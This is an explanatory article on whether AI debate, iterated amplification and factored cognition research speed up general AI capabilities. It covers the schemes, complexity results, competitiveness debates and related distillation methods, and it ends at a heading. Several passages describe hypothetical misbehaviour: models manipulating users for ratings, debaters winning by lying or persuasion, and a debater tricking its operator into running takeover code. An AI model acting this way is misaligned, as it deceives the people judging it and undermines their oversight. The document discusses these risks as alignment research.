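# Capability externalities of AI debate and iterated amplification research

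## What the three schemes are and what a capability externality is

Iterated amplification, factored cognition and debate are proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI and at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set them out in 2018. The proposals belong to AI alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In each, a person gets help from the same kind of system they are supervising, so they can judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them. That help may also make the system more capable in general. Since at least 2022, safety researchers have published concerns that safety work can speed up the development of the technology whose dangers it is meant to reduce.

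### The shared problem

To train a machine learning system, developers need a training signal, which is some measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. No program can measure how well a car is being driven, but a person can watch and judge. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge whether someone else has done it well. Developers could judge a transit system by how it turns out, but they would have to wait about ten years for each result.

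In that position, developers tend to use something they can measure instead, such as whether people like the answer. People reward answers that look right to them, and these are mostly right as long as people can check the work. When people can't check it, training rewards answers for looking right, whether or not they are. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report. With strong enough training, it might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

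Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, summarizes the proposed remedy as requiring the AI system in training to help with the training. Amplification and debate are two ways to arrange that help. Factored cognition is more of a hypothesis about the nature of hard tasks, and amplification and debate both rely on it to some degree.

### Amplification and distillation

In amplification, a person (or a model) answers a harder question by having many copies of a model answer parts of it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, talked through the example of choosing a holiday destination in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which climates they like, what flights cost and whether their passport is in order. A copy of an AI model answers each one, and the person weighs the answers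 and picks a destination.

The person with all those helpers does better than the person alone, but the procedure is slow. In distillation, developers remove the delay by training a model to give the procedure's answers directly. The new model then becomes the helper, the person uses it to take on somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. This process is called iterated amplification, or IDA.

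Nobody in this loop has a correct answer to compare against. Christiano and colleagues stress that the goal is defined only by how the person breaks up the question and combines the replies, which includes value judgments such as how much money a warmer beach is worth. They hope the model will learn those judgments along with the skill. The scheme assumes that several copies of the model, coordinated by a person, do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better, the next model still has something to learn from.

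### Factored cognition

How far this can go depends on whether difficult thinking can be broken into smaller pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explores this with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could find out a lot, but probably not what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, if you have never met that branch of physics. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you could also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as able and motivated as you are, and each also has only 15 minutes, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If every copy also had 100 copies to help it, the two layers would put some 10,000 quarter-hours, or roughly 2,500 hours, of thought behind a single answer. Ought asks what such a tree of people could and could not do.

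Factored cognition means breaking a reasoning task into small, mostly independent parts, so that someone who never sees the whole can do or check each one. Ought wanted this for training, because short, explicit steps in narrow contexts leave a record that a model can learn to imitate. But a task can be broken up without any training. A programmer can write code that sends the parts to an existing model and combines the results, and in September 2022 Ought released a Python library for writing such programs.

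Harth states the strong form of the hypothesis, that every question breaks down into easier ones whose answers settle it. If that fails at some level of difficulty, iterated amplification may stall there, because the person can no longer find questions the helper can answer. Even if a good breakdown exists, the person may not be clever enough to find it, whereas in debate the models find it.

### Debate

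In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a game. The simplest version works as follows.

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
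5. The game is zero-sum: each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the earlier holiday question, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Two strong opponents steer towards the point that decides the answer, so the judge only has to rule on that point and nobody has to work through Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. An agent that switches its answer to Hawaii halfway through should lose.

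Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should push models towards it. Otherwise, training would reward successful lying. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and researchers have since run experiments with people and with language models as debaters, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

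In debate training, one model plays both sides and the judge's verdict serves as the training signal. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the kinds of statement that win more likely. Barnes warned against treating debate as a one-off check. A person who reads a single transcript has little reason to trust the winner, since the loser may have been too weak to raise the relevant criticism. Many rounds of training are supposed to fix that weakness. Irving and colleagues note that the trained model need not argue at all in use, since the game can stop once it has stated an answer. Some researchers also use "debate" for models that discuss a question before answering it, without training on a verdict. This is inference-time debate, and a gain from it is weak evidence of what debate training would do.

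Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for thinking that the game extends a judge's reach. Replace the person with a program H that runs fast, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. On its own, H(q) settles the problems that computer scientists call P. Let an agent hand H a proposed solution x to check, and H can settle the class NP, where the condition for a yes is

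∃x H(q, x),

that is, some x exists that H accepts. Let an opponent reply with any objection y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y):

some x exists that H still accepts whatever the objection. Each further round adds another such layer. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same fast judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play by both agents, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, since they expect no practical model to get that far. By the same analogy amplification comes out equally strong, because PSPACE also has a definition in terms of questions nested inside questions.

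### Capability externalities

A capability externality is an increase in the general abilities of AI systems that is a side effect of safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sets out the term, as "capabilities externalities", in a guide to judging whether a piece of research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Its examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments.

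Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety and the same on general ability. Model C scores higher than A on both. The rise in general ability from A to C is the externality, and it leaves the effect on overall safety unclear, because a more able system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They do not call capability bad in itself, but they ask researchers to measure a method's effects on both its safety goal and general ability, and to show that the balance between the two has improved. A technique's differential benefit is how much more it advances safety than general capability.

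One of their examples, truthfulness, is close to debate. They split this apparent safety goal into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty, and they advise safety researchers not to work on accuracy because it is plainly a general capability. Debate and amplification are hard to classify by this rule. Both aim at correct answers to difficult questions, which is accuracy. But Barnes described the aim of debate as getting a model to tell people what it already knows, which is closer to honesty, and added that debate would not help a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. A method that only draws out what a model knows does not add knowledge, but users would still find the model more useful, and its scores on ordinary tests would rise if the questions were ordinary ones.

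*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts proposing a research programme, makes minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars, arguing that safety work which advances capabilities cannot safely spread to a large research community. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal by one researcher, complains that nobody seems to have examined the trade-off thoroughly, and suggests that other researchers' relaxed attitude may come partly from wanting to continue their own research.

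### Resemblance, influence and counterfactual effect

Anyone who calls a gain in ability a side effect of safety research makes a claim about causes. The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for can establish that a method raises general ability. They cannot establish where a company got the method it uses, or whether it would have found it anyway. Three claims of rising strength need separating here:

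- *Resemblance*: a capability method looks like the safety scheme.
- *Influence*: the people who built the method took it from the safety scheme.
- *Counterfactual effect*: without the safety work, the method would have come later or not at all.

Comparing two descriptions is enough to establish resemblance, but it doesn't show which method influenced the other. Iterated amplification closely resembles Expert Iteration, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method in which search improves a system's choices and the system then learns to imitate the search, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A later system that looks like iterated amplification may therefore descend from Expert Iteration. Evidence of influence includes a citation, a researcher who moved from one project to the other, or an explicit statement. Irving and colleagues, for example, wrote that they found debate while trying to understand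 amplification better. Nobody can observe a counterfactual effect, so estimates of it have to rest on who else was working on the problem and how obvious the next step was.

A hypothetical case shows how much the claims can differ. An insurance company uses a language model to summarise claim files, but the model loses track in long ones. The engineers write a program that cuts each file into sections, sends each section to a separate copy of the model and has a last copy merge the results. This design fits the description of factored cognition, but the engineers have never heard of Ought. They copied the claims department, which has always divided thick files among several clerks, so the program would have gone into service on the same day even if no safety researcher had ever written about decomposition. If an engineer had instead taken the design from Ought's library while a colleague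 was a week away from the same idea, Ought would certainly have influenced the program, but the counterfactual effect would have been one week.

The schemes' designers wanted them to keep pace with less safe ways of training, so the schemes probably affect capability too. They could plausibly do so in four ways. Amplification and distillation could let a model improve itself by learning from what its own copies achieve together, with few new human examples. Task decomposition could be used in agent scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model, split up its tasks, call tools and combine the results without changing the model itself. Debate could produce more accurate answers, and so more accurate rewards for training on tasks that have no answer key. Debate training could also make models more persuasive, whether or not they are right. For this reason, *Scalable agent alignment via reward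 modeling* (2018) lists among its open questions whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuading and deceiving.

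## Why the schemes are designed to match unsafe methods

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the amplification and debate proposals, argues that a safe way of training AI will achieve little unless it is also competitive, meaning that it produces systems about as capable as the unsafe alternatives at about the same cost. He reasons that if a careful company sells an assistant that is safe but clearly worse than a rival's, customers will go to the rival. The careful company must then copy the rival's methods or lose its place in the market, and either way people end up using the unsafe system.

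Christiano therefore wants a competitive safe version of every potentially unsafe technique that developers use now or invent later. This includes all of reinforcement learning and, more broadly, deep learning (the training of large neural networks). He hopes developers will use iterated amplification whenever they train a system with deep learning.

### The trade-off between safety and ability

A careful company has a problem because the least risky training methods also limit what a model can do. To train a personal assistant, for example, it could reward the model according to how satisfied the user is with the eventual outcome. The model could then discover strategies that no human assistant would think of. But satisfaction is only a stand-in for what the user cares about, and a strong model may learn to manipulate it.

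At the cautious end, the company could train the model to copy a good human assistant, or have a supervisor reward each small action that seems reasonable. Both methods keep the model close to what people already do, which removes much of the risk but also most of the chance that the model will do better than people.

Vetoing whatever looks doubtful doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse every proposal they don't understand and give up many things the AI could have done for them.

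Iterated amplification is meant to avoid this choice. Each round trains the model with a cautious method, such as imitation, and should require nothing of it that its overseer does not already know how to do. The model is meant to improve because the overseer has better helpers each round. The finished model should cost no more to run than any other model of its size. It is less clear whether training it would be affordable, though Christiano expects the rounds to run alongside ordinary training without adding time.

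The trade-off also arises within the scheme, however. Developers can train the next model to imitate the overseer or reward it for actions the overseer approves of. Imitation limits the model to actions the overseer would have taken, while approval lets it find better ones but also ones that merely exploit the overseer's mistakes. Christiano prefers approval, arguing that a model weaker than its overseer loses no ability this way because it can rely on the overseer's judgment of long-term consequences.

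### Two kinds of competitiveness

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) divides the requirement into *training competitiveness* and *performance competitiveness*. A procedure is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the entire lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI to do. A procedure that takes ten years of expert labour fails on training, even if the resulting system is superb. A procedure that is easy to carry out but yields a system good only at proving theorems fails on performance, although Christiano would count it as a partial success if the system helped people in important ways.

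The training standard doesn't require a safe method to cost as little as an unsafe one, since a team that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety. Hubinger also cares about how capable the resulting system is. He points out that doing nothing is quite safe in that it causes no catastrophe, but it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. He wants a proposal to reduce the overall danger, for example by showing others how to build safe advanced AI or by producing a system strong enough to help with alignment research, and a weak system would do little of either.

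Five of Hubinger's 11 proposals build on amplification. The simplest repeatedly alternates amplification with distillation by imitation. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the model would end up imitating an endless tree of people who consult one another, so the scheme's performance depends on what such a tree could do. Hubinger thinks the scheme should be performance competitive if the people who supply the training data can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. It will not be if some important tasks need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

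He is cautiously hopeful about training. He thinks imitating human language, including images and video, is likely to be competitive on highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making but unlikely to be on fine motor control. The scheme would then be competitive if most of the economic value of advanced AI comes from cognitive work. It could still fail at its safety check, in which a person helped by an earlier version of the model inspects the new one for deception. If training never produces a model transparent enough to pass, the team cannot proceed.

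The two aims also conflict. The overseer is always at least as strong as the target the model learned to imitate, but the model may compress what it learned and become stronger than that target. Hubinger regards this compression as necessary for training competitiveness, but it also weakens the assurance that the overseer can keep up with the model.

Debate faces the same two tests. Training requires whole arguments from both sides and a verdict on each debate, and later experiments have partly measured this overhead. Performance depends on how far debate lets a judge decide questions the judge could not work out alone, and Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about this.

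### The complexity result

The theorem extends the problems a fast judge can settle from NP to PSPACE. In NP, the judge checks a single answer, such as a school timetable. Finding a timetable with no clashes can take a very long time, but a fast program can go down a proposed one and confirm that it works, so the timetable serves as a short proof.

Some questions have no such proof because an opponent is involved. In a three-move game, for example, the first player goes left or right, the second player goes left or right, and the first player then chooses between two endings.

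| First player opens | Second player replies | Endings the first player can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | win, loss |
| Left | Right | loss, win |
| Right | Left | win, win |
| Right | Right | loss, loss |

The first player can force a win by opening left, because either reply leaves them a winning final move. A single winning ending doesn't prove this, since it only shows that the first player can win if the opponent cooperates. A full proof would have to give a final move for every reply, which is easy here but infeasible in a longer game. A game of 40 alternating moves with two options per move has about 1.1 trillion endings, and a winning plan would have to cover more than a million sequences of replies.

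Now let two debaters argue about the 40-move game. One claims that the first player can force a win and makes that player's moves. The other denies it and makes the second player's moves. They play a single game, and the judge checks that the moves were legal and looks at the one position where it ended. Writing W for that final check, the claim under dispute is

∃m₁ ∀m₂ ∃m₃ … ∀m₄₀ W(m₁, …, m₄₀),

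with one layer for each move. If the claim is true, a perfect player on the yes side wins whatever the other does. If it is false, a perfect player on the no side wins. The judge gets the right answer after reading 40 moves and one ending.

A computer could also settle the question without any debate. It would try one line of play at a time, remember only the current line and a short note at each move, and reuse the same memory for the next line. This takes an enormous amount of time but very little memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved that it is even larger than P, the problems the judge could settle alone. If that belief is correct, debate adds power, as it is meant to, by letting the same limited judge supervise work far beyond the reach of a judge who checks a single answer.

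### What the theorem assumes

The debaters must play perfectly. In the small game, if the yes side opens right, the no side replies right and both remaining endings are losses for yes. The judge then records the wrong answer without having made a mistake. In the 40-move game, a debater might have to search a tree with a trillion endings to be sure of every move. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses this weakness. The 2018 framework assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. In the 2024 protocols, the honest side succeeds with a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that is allowed exponentially many.

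The simplest protocol of this kind repeatedly halves the computation in dispute. One debater claims that a long computation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory looked like halfway through. The other picks whichever half contains an error and asks for the state in the middle of that half. For a computation of a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check. If the claim was honest, every step is valid, so the challenger cannot find an error.

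The judge must also be right, because even one mistake can reverse the verdict. Suppose the judge misreads one of the eight endings in the table, taking the win after left and then right for a loss. The no side can now answer left with right, and every remaining ending looks like a loss to the judge. A strong debater steers the game towards the place where the judge goes wrong. Human judges have biases that debaters could learn to find in the same way.

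Later work requires something weaker than perfection. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline a structured argument that a system trained by debate is safe. The developer must show that training came close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy, and that near such an equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. Human input must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people judge. The protocol also needs a stability condition, which is that the computation that debate shortens must not be sensitive to small changes in its input probabilities. Buhl and colleagues believe this protocol avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater builds a long false argument without knowing where its flaw is, and the opponent may be unable to locate the flaw either.

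The theorem does not show how close a given amount of training will bring a model to perfect play. It concerns how difficulty grows as questions get longer, and most useful questions are not games with a fixed rule for who won. Like a proof that a learning algorithm would converge under ideal conditions, it helps identify schemes that are unlikely to work, but a scheme that passes may still do badly in practice. The theoretical power also depends heavily on the idealisation. If the judge can look up small parts of an object too large to read, through pointers that nobody can tamper with, amplification can decide every problem that any computer program can, which no one expects of a trained model.

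### Does a competitive scheme add capability?

To be competitive, a scheme must turn data and computing power into a model about as capable as the best unsafe method would produce. One objection to this goal is that any procedure that achieves it is a method for building capable AI, whatever its inventors intended, so research on competitive safety schemes is necessarily capability research. On this view, the PSPACE result shows how much capability the designers wanted.

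A method can build capable systems without adding to what developers could already build, so the argument establishes less than it seems to. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best unsafe method costs $100 million and yields a model that completes 60% of a set of long office tasks. If debate training reaches 60% for the same money, developers get a safer way to build an equally capable model, and the best model in the world is no better than before. If it costs $150 million and reaches 50%, it adds nothing to capabilities, and most companies will ignore it, which is the outcome Christiano wanted to avoid. If it reaches 80% for $100 million, even companies with no interest in safety will adopt it, and the best models will become more capable.

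Matching can still have an indirect effect. A company that had held back because it lacked a safe method might go ahead once it had one, and might take more risk than the method justifies. But a real jump in ability has to come from tasks that existing methods handle badly, which are mostly tasks that people cannot check. Suppose a company trains a model to draft contracts. Paying a lawyer to read an entire contract for each training example would cost far too much, so the company settles for a quick impression. If a debate leads the lawyer straight to two clauses that conflict, the grade becomes more accurate at little extra cost, and the model learns to draft better contracts.

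Trustworthy answers are also useful in themselves. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic described the hope that every answer people rely on would rest on something a person fully understood. Customers would pay for such answers. The scheme would improve capability most on the tasks where safety most needs it.

How much debate or amplification would add to AI capabilities depends on how well unsafe methods can do on tasks where people can't check the work. Christiano would call the research a success if it produced models competitive with the best that anyone else was making, and he expects those models to look basically like the unaligned models people would have trained anyway. This assumes that unsafe methods will learn these tasks on their own, for instance by training on eventual results, in which case the schemes add little.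 The externality would be large only if unsafe methods stalled on these tasks. But then careful developers would face no strong rival on them, which weakens the reason for insisting on competitiveness.

Both worries can hold only if they are about when an ability arrives. If unsafe methods would be able to do some task in five years and a working scheme can do it in three, the competitive pressure is real, and the scheme has still brought the ability forward by two years.

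### Can a scheme be safe without being competitive?

Developers could avoid the externality by dropping the requirement to match unsafe methods and settling for a scheme that is safe and somewhat weak. Michael Cohen came close to proposing this in an Alignment Forum post, *The “AI Debate” Debate*. He was most worried that a debater would trick its operator into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favour. Developers might prevent this by limiting how far ahead the debaters plan, or by shutting the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. Once that was prevented, he saw no need to settle in advance whether people can judge arguments far above their level, because failure there would not be catastrophic and developers could try debate out and adjust it.

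Paul Christiano replied that it is "unlikely for a scheme like debate to be safe without being approximately competitive". Debate is supposed to produce honest answers that people can use to keep a malicious system in check. If those answers are much weaker than what the malicious system can produce, people must supervise something smarter than themselves without real help. He added that by the time an AI could kill its operator to win a debate, someone else's AI would probably already have killed the operator for money. In his view, safety without competitiveness matters mainly when one developer has a very large lead.

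Cohen objected that the word "safe" should be reserved for an AI that is not trying to kill anyone, a standard that a weak system can meet. He also thought the leading one or two teams would probably be months ahead of others, perhaps more than a year, which would give a safe but weaker system time to be useful. Christiano disagreed about the lead, and Cohen became less confident and suggested that researchers make separate plans for having such a lead and not having one. Cohen also pointed out in *The "AI Debate" Debate* that an overseer and its model can be evenly matched without either matching other companies' projects.

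Christiano answered that debate uses aligned agents to guide the training. If those agents are not competitive with the model being trained, he expected training, in the limit, to produce a model that would kill its operators. Developers could hold the model back until the overseer is stronger, but he did not see how to keep that arrangement stable. Cohen was also uncomfortable with two evenly matched debaters who would both kill him if they could. He compared them to two basketball players racing to score from opposite ends of the three-point line, whose shots keep colliding above the hoop, and he thought one shot would eventually go in.

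Cohen's distinction between the overseer and outside rivals holds up despite Christiano's reply. For safety within a training run, the overseer has to keep pace only with the model being trained, even if that model is well behind the best ones elsewhere. The need to match other companies comes from the separate argument about market pressure. But a procedure that lets a person keep pace with a strong model also gets better answers out of that model than the person could get alone, and once a laboratory publishes the procedure, any competitor can apply it to a stronger model.

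## Amplification and distillation as a form of self-improvement

In iterated amplification, a fast model gets help to produce better answers slowly, learns to produce those answers quickly, and repeats the process from its new level. This loop is useful to anyone who wants more capable AI, whether or not they care about safety. But a published safety method helps competitors only if it contains something they lack, and game-playing programs were already using nearly the same loop in 2017, a year before the first amplification experiments appeared.

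### The loop in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their program combines a neural network, which looks at a position and suggests a move at once, with a slower tree search. The search plays out 10,000 possible continuations and picks the move it explored most, because it spends more effort on lines that lead to wins.

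1. The network plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. At each position, the search looks ahead and chooses a move.
3. A new network trains to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next search towards promising moves, so the same amount of searching finds better ones.

Step 4 makes a large difference. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Guidance halved the search's speed, but an unguided search given twice as many continuations won only 56% of its games against the original unguided search. In later rounds, the fast network outplayed the slow searches it had learned from earlier. The finished program, which started with only the rules, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program with extensive hand-written Hex knowledge, when both searched the same number of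 continuations.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero uses the same loop. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a network that starts with random play and learns to predict both the moves its search will choose and the winner of the game. After three days of playing itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Anthony and colleagues estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program.

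### The same loop without a scoreboard

In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, a person splits a question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The person is slower than the model and would take too long to do this for every training question, so a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. The imitator then works through many more questions with the first model's help, and the first model trains on the results. All of these steps run in parallel.

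The first model begins by answering at random, so its help is useless, and at first it can learn only the answers to easy questions that the person can answer alone. The range of questions it can answer then grows.

| | Expert iteration | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | A network suggests a move | A model answers a question |
| Slow, better answer | A search tries many continuations, guided by the network | A person, or a trained imitator, combines the model's answers to subquestions |
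| Training | The network imitates the search | The model imitates the combined answer |
| Next round | A better network makes the search stronger | A better model gives better answers to subquestions |
| Correction from outside | The rules decide who won | None |

Christiano and colleagues emphasise the difference in the last row. In expert iteration, the search optimises for a goal that someone has already written down, such as winning at Hex, whereas amplification relies only on the person's judgment.

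### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small puzzles that a computer can also solve exactly. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The system splits a 40-step question into two 20-step questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first. The other puzzles are to evaluate a variable in a chain of 64 definitions, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest route between two points in a network, and find which of several trees a point belongs to.

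"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to a program that showed how to split a question.

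That apparent thousandfold saving came under easy conditions. A short hand-written program split the tasks in place of a person, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real tasks. The program received the correct answer whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as where an item goes in a single step, so the bottom of every tree was free of error. Both methods learned skills that a conventional algorithm already had. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without a reward, but they did not produce a new ability.

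Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting training signals on tasks that people cannot judge. The first was that machine learning systems could then perform new tasks. The second, which concerns safety, was that complicated goals could be specified better. New capabilities were therefore a stated aim of the paper as well as a possible side effect.

### How errors get into the training data

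Without an external check on correctness, errors can accumulate during amplification. For example, a model might add two numbers with a 1% error rate. To add four numbers, a person asks one copy for the sum of the first two, another for the sum of the last two, and a third to add the two results. All three additions are correct about 97% of the time, since 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. The model then trains on these answers to give four-number sums in one step.

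To add eight numbers, the person gets two four-number sums from the new model and has it add them together. If the new model copied its teacher perfectly, the result depends on seven additions in all, and the chance that every one is right is

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932.

About 7% of the eight-number sums in the next round of training data are therefore wrong, and they look the same as the correct ones. After three more rounds, the model is adding 64 numbers, which takes 63 additions, and only 53% of its sums are right. Real distillation also adds mistakes.

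How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If it slips at random, giving a different wrong total each time, the errors have no pattern to learn, and the person can also ask three copies and take the majority answer. If the slips are independent, this cuts the error per addition from 1% to about 0.03%, and 99.8% of the eight-number sums come out right.

But suppose the model always fails to carry when both numbers end in 9, so that 19 + 29 comes out as 38. With random numbers this also happens once in a hundred additions. Three copies now all give the same wrong total. Because the missing carry is a regular pattern in the data, training picks it up, and the model that learns to add eight numbers also learns the mistake.

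A calculator would fix this. The model could try several answers to each sum, and only those the calculator confirms would go into the training data. Once it has answered 48 for 19 + 29 a few times, it learns to carry. Each round then starts from correct answers, so mistakes no longer accumulate. In Go, the result of the game provides the same check. If the network mistakes a losing position for a winning one, the search will steer towards it, the program will lose games from there, and the next network will train on those losses.

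The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of the problem. On the 64-item puzzle, the model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, and that system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was one level below. The errors stayed manageable, probably because the basic facts were correct and the easy levels soon approached perfect accuracy. The splitting program could also return a question mark when the answers it received contradicted each other. This catches mistakes that differ between two routes to an answer, but not mistakes that are the same along every route.

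### Who had the idea first

Christiano had been publishing blog posts about the idea since 2016, at first under names such as "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification". In one of them, *Capability amplification* (reposted in 2019), he imagines a system that does not know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and work out from the answers that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and the system can answer a question that the system could not answer alone.

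If amplification and distillation can be repeated, they are a general recipe for making AI more capable. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post that anyone who could amplify a weak system *efficiently* could start from a neural network with random weights and keep going until the whole problem was solved. He took this as a reason to doubt that an efficient amplifier would be easy to find. Christiano's proposal allows the amplified system to be very slow, and the system can do no more than the endless tree of people could. Christiano doubted, for example, that people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus could together write a good textbook on general relativity.

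Anthony and colleagues published expert iteration in May 2017. They motivated it with psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning, and cited nothing by Christiano. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. According to Anthony and colleagues, its developers had independently developed the same algorithm and had submitted their paper before expert iteration was published.

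Christiano responded the next day in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where he called the program a "nice proof-of-concept" of his alignment strategy and compared the two loops. He hoped that a way of improving a system without changing its aims could be built into AlphaGo Zero's design, so that researchers could test it immediately. He wrongly describes the program as playing games out to the end during its search, whereas Silver and Hassabis list the absence of such playouts among its differences from earlier versions. The network instead learns from the results of finished games during training.

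The paper by Christiano and colleagues followed in 2018 and cited both expert iteration and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. They also traced this family of methods back to Q-learning and dynamic programming, much older methods that improve an estimate by looking one step ahead and storing the result.

Christiano's posts came first, but nothing in this sequence of events suggests that the game researchers drew on them. Where there is evidence of influence, the game programs influenced the safety work. The posts seem to have made almost no difference to game research, because two teams found the amplification and distillation loop independently within months of each other.

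### From board games to language models

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which applied this loop to language models and was partly inspired by expert iteration. The model writes out its reasoning on a set of questions, the developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it before trying again. STaR uses an answer key in place of the rules of a game, and written reasoning in place of search.

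Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Meta came closer to amplification in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* because they worked without labeled answers. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using intermediate steps or several prompts, then trained the same model to give those final answers directly. To filter out bad examples, they checked the model's answers for consistency, for instance by sampling eight and keeping the majority answer.

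| Task | Direct answers | Slow method | Direct answers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following a series of coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions with biasing information added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Picking the reply that people preferred | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Mathematical word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

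Of the tasks in this work, the fourth most closely resembles a round of iterated amplification. The slow method, Branch-Solve-Merge, has the model list the criteria for a good reply, judge the two replies on each criterion separately, and average the scores. This is factored cognition, with fixed prompts instead of a person splitting up the question. It used about 2,100 tokens (pieces of words) per judgment. After distillation, the model needed four tokens and agreed with people more often than it had when using the slow method. On this test, it also agreed with them more often than GPT-4, a stronger model from OpenAI, did.

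The addition example suggests how a student can do better than its teacher. If the teacher's errors are mostly random, taking a majority vote removes many of them, and the student learns the rule that remains. Amplification accounted for only part of the gain, however. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letters task, with the same filter, accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement to 98% was therefore available without slow reasoning.

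The slow method got about half of the mathematical problems right, but the student learned nothing from its answers, presumably because it had to produce in one step a result that takes several steps to work out. Amplification can therefore produce answers that distillation fails to pass on, at least when the student is not allowed to write out its reasoning. The experiment also stopped after a single round. Yu and colleagues thought that running the process continuously would be worth exploring, but they did not test whether errors would build up over repeated rounds.

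They cite neither expert iteration nor iterated amplification. They compare the method to a driver who has to think about a new route at first and later drives it without thinking. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) proposes the whole cycle, in which practice turns slow reasoning into fast ability and the fast ability then strengthens slow reasoning. It also cites work on the psychology of skill, from 1967 and 1988. Evidently, researchers who start from how people learn to drive or play tennis can arrive at this cycle without reading about AI alignment.

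### LADDER and its checker

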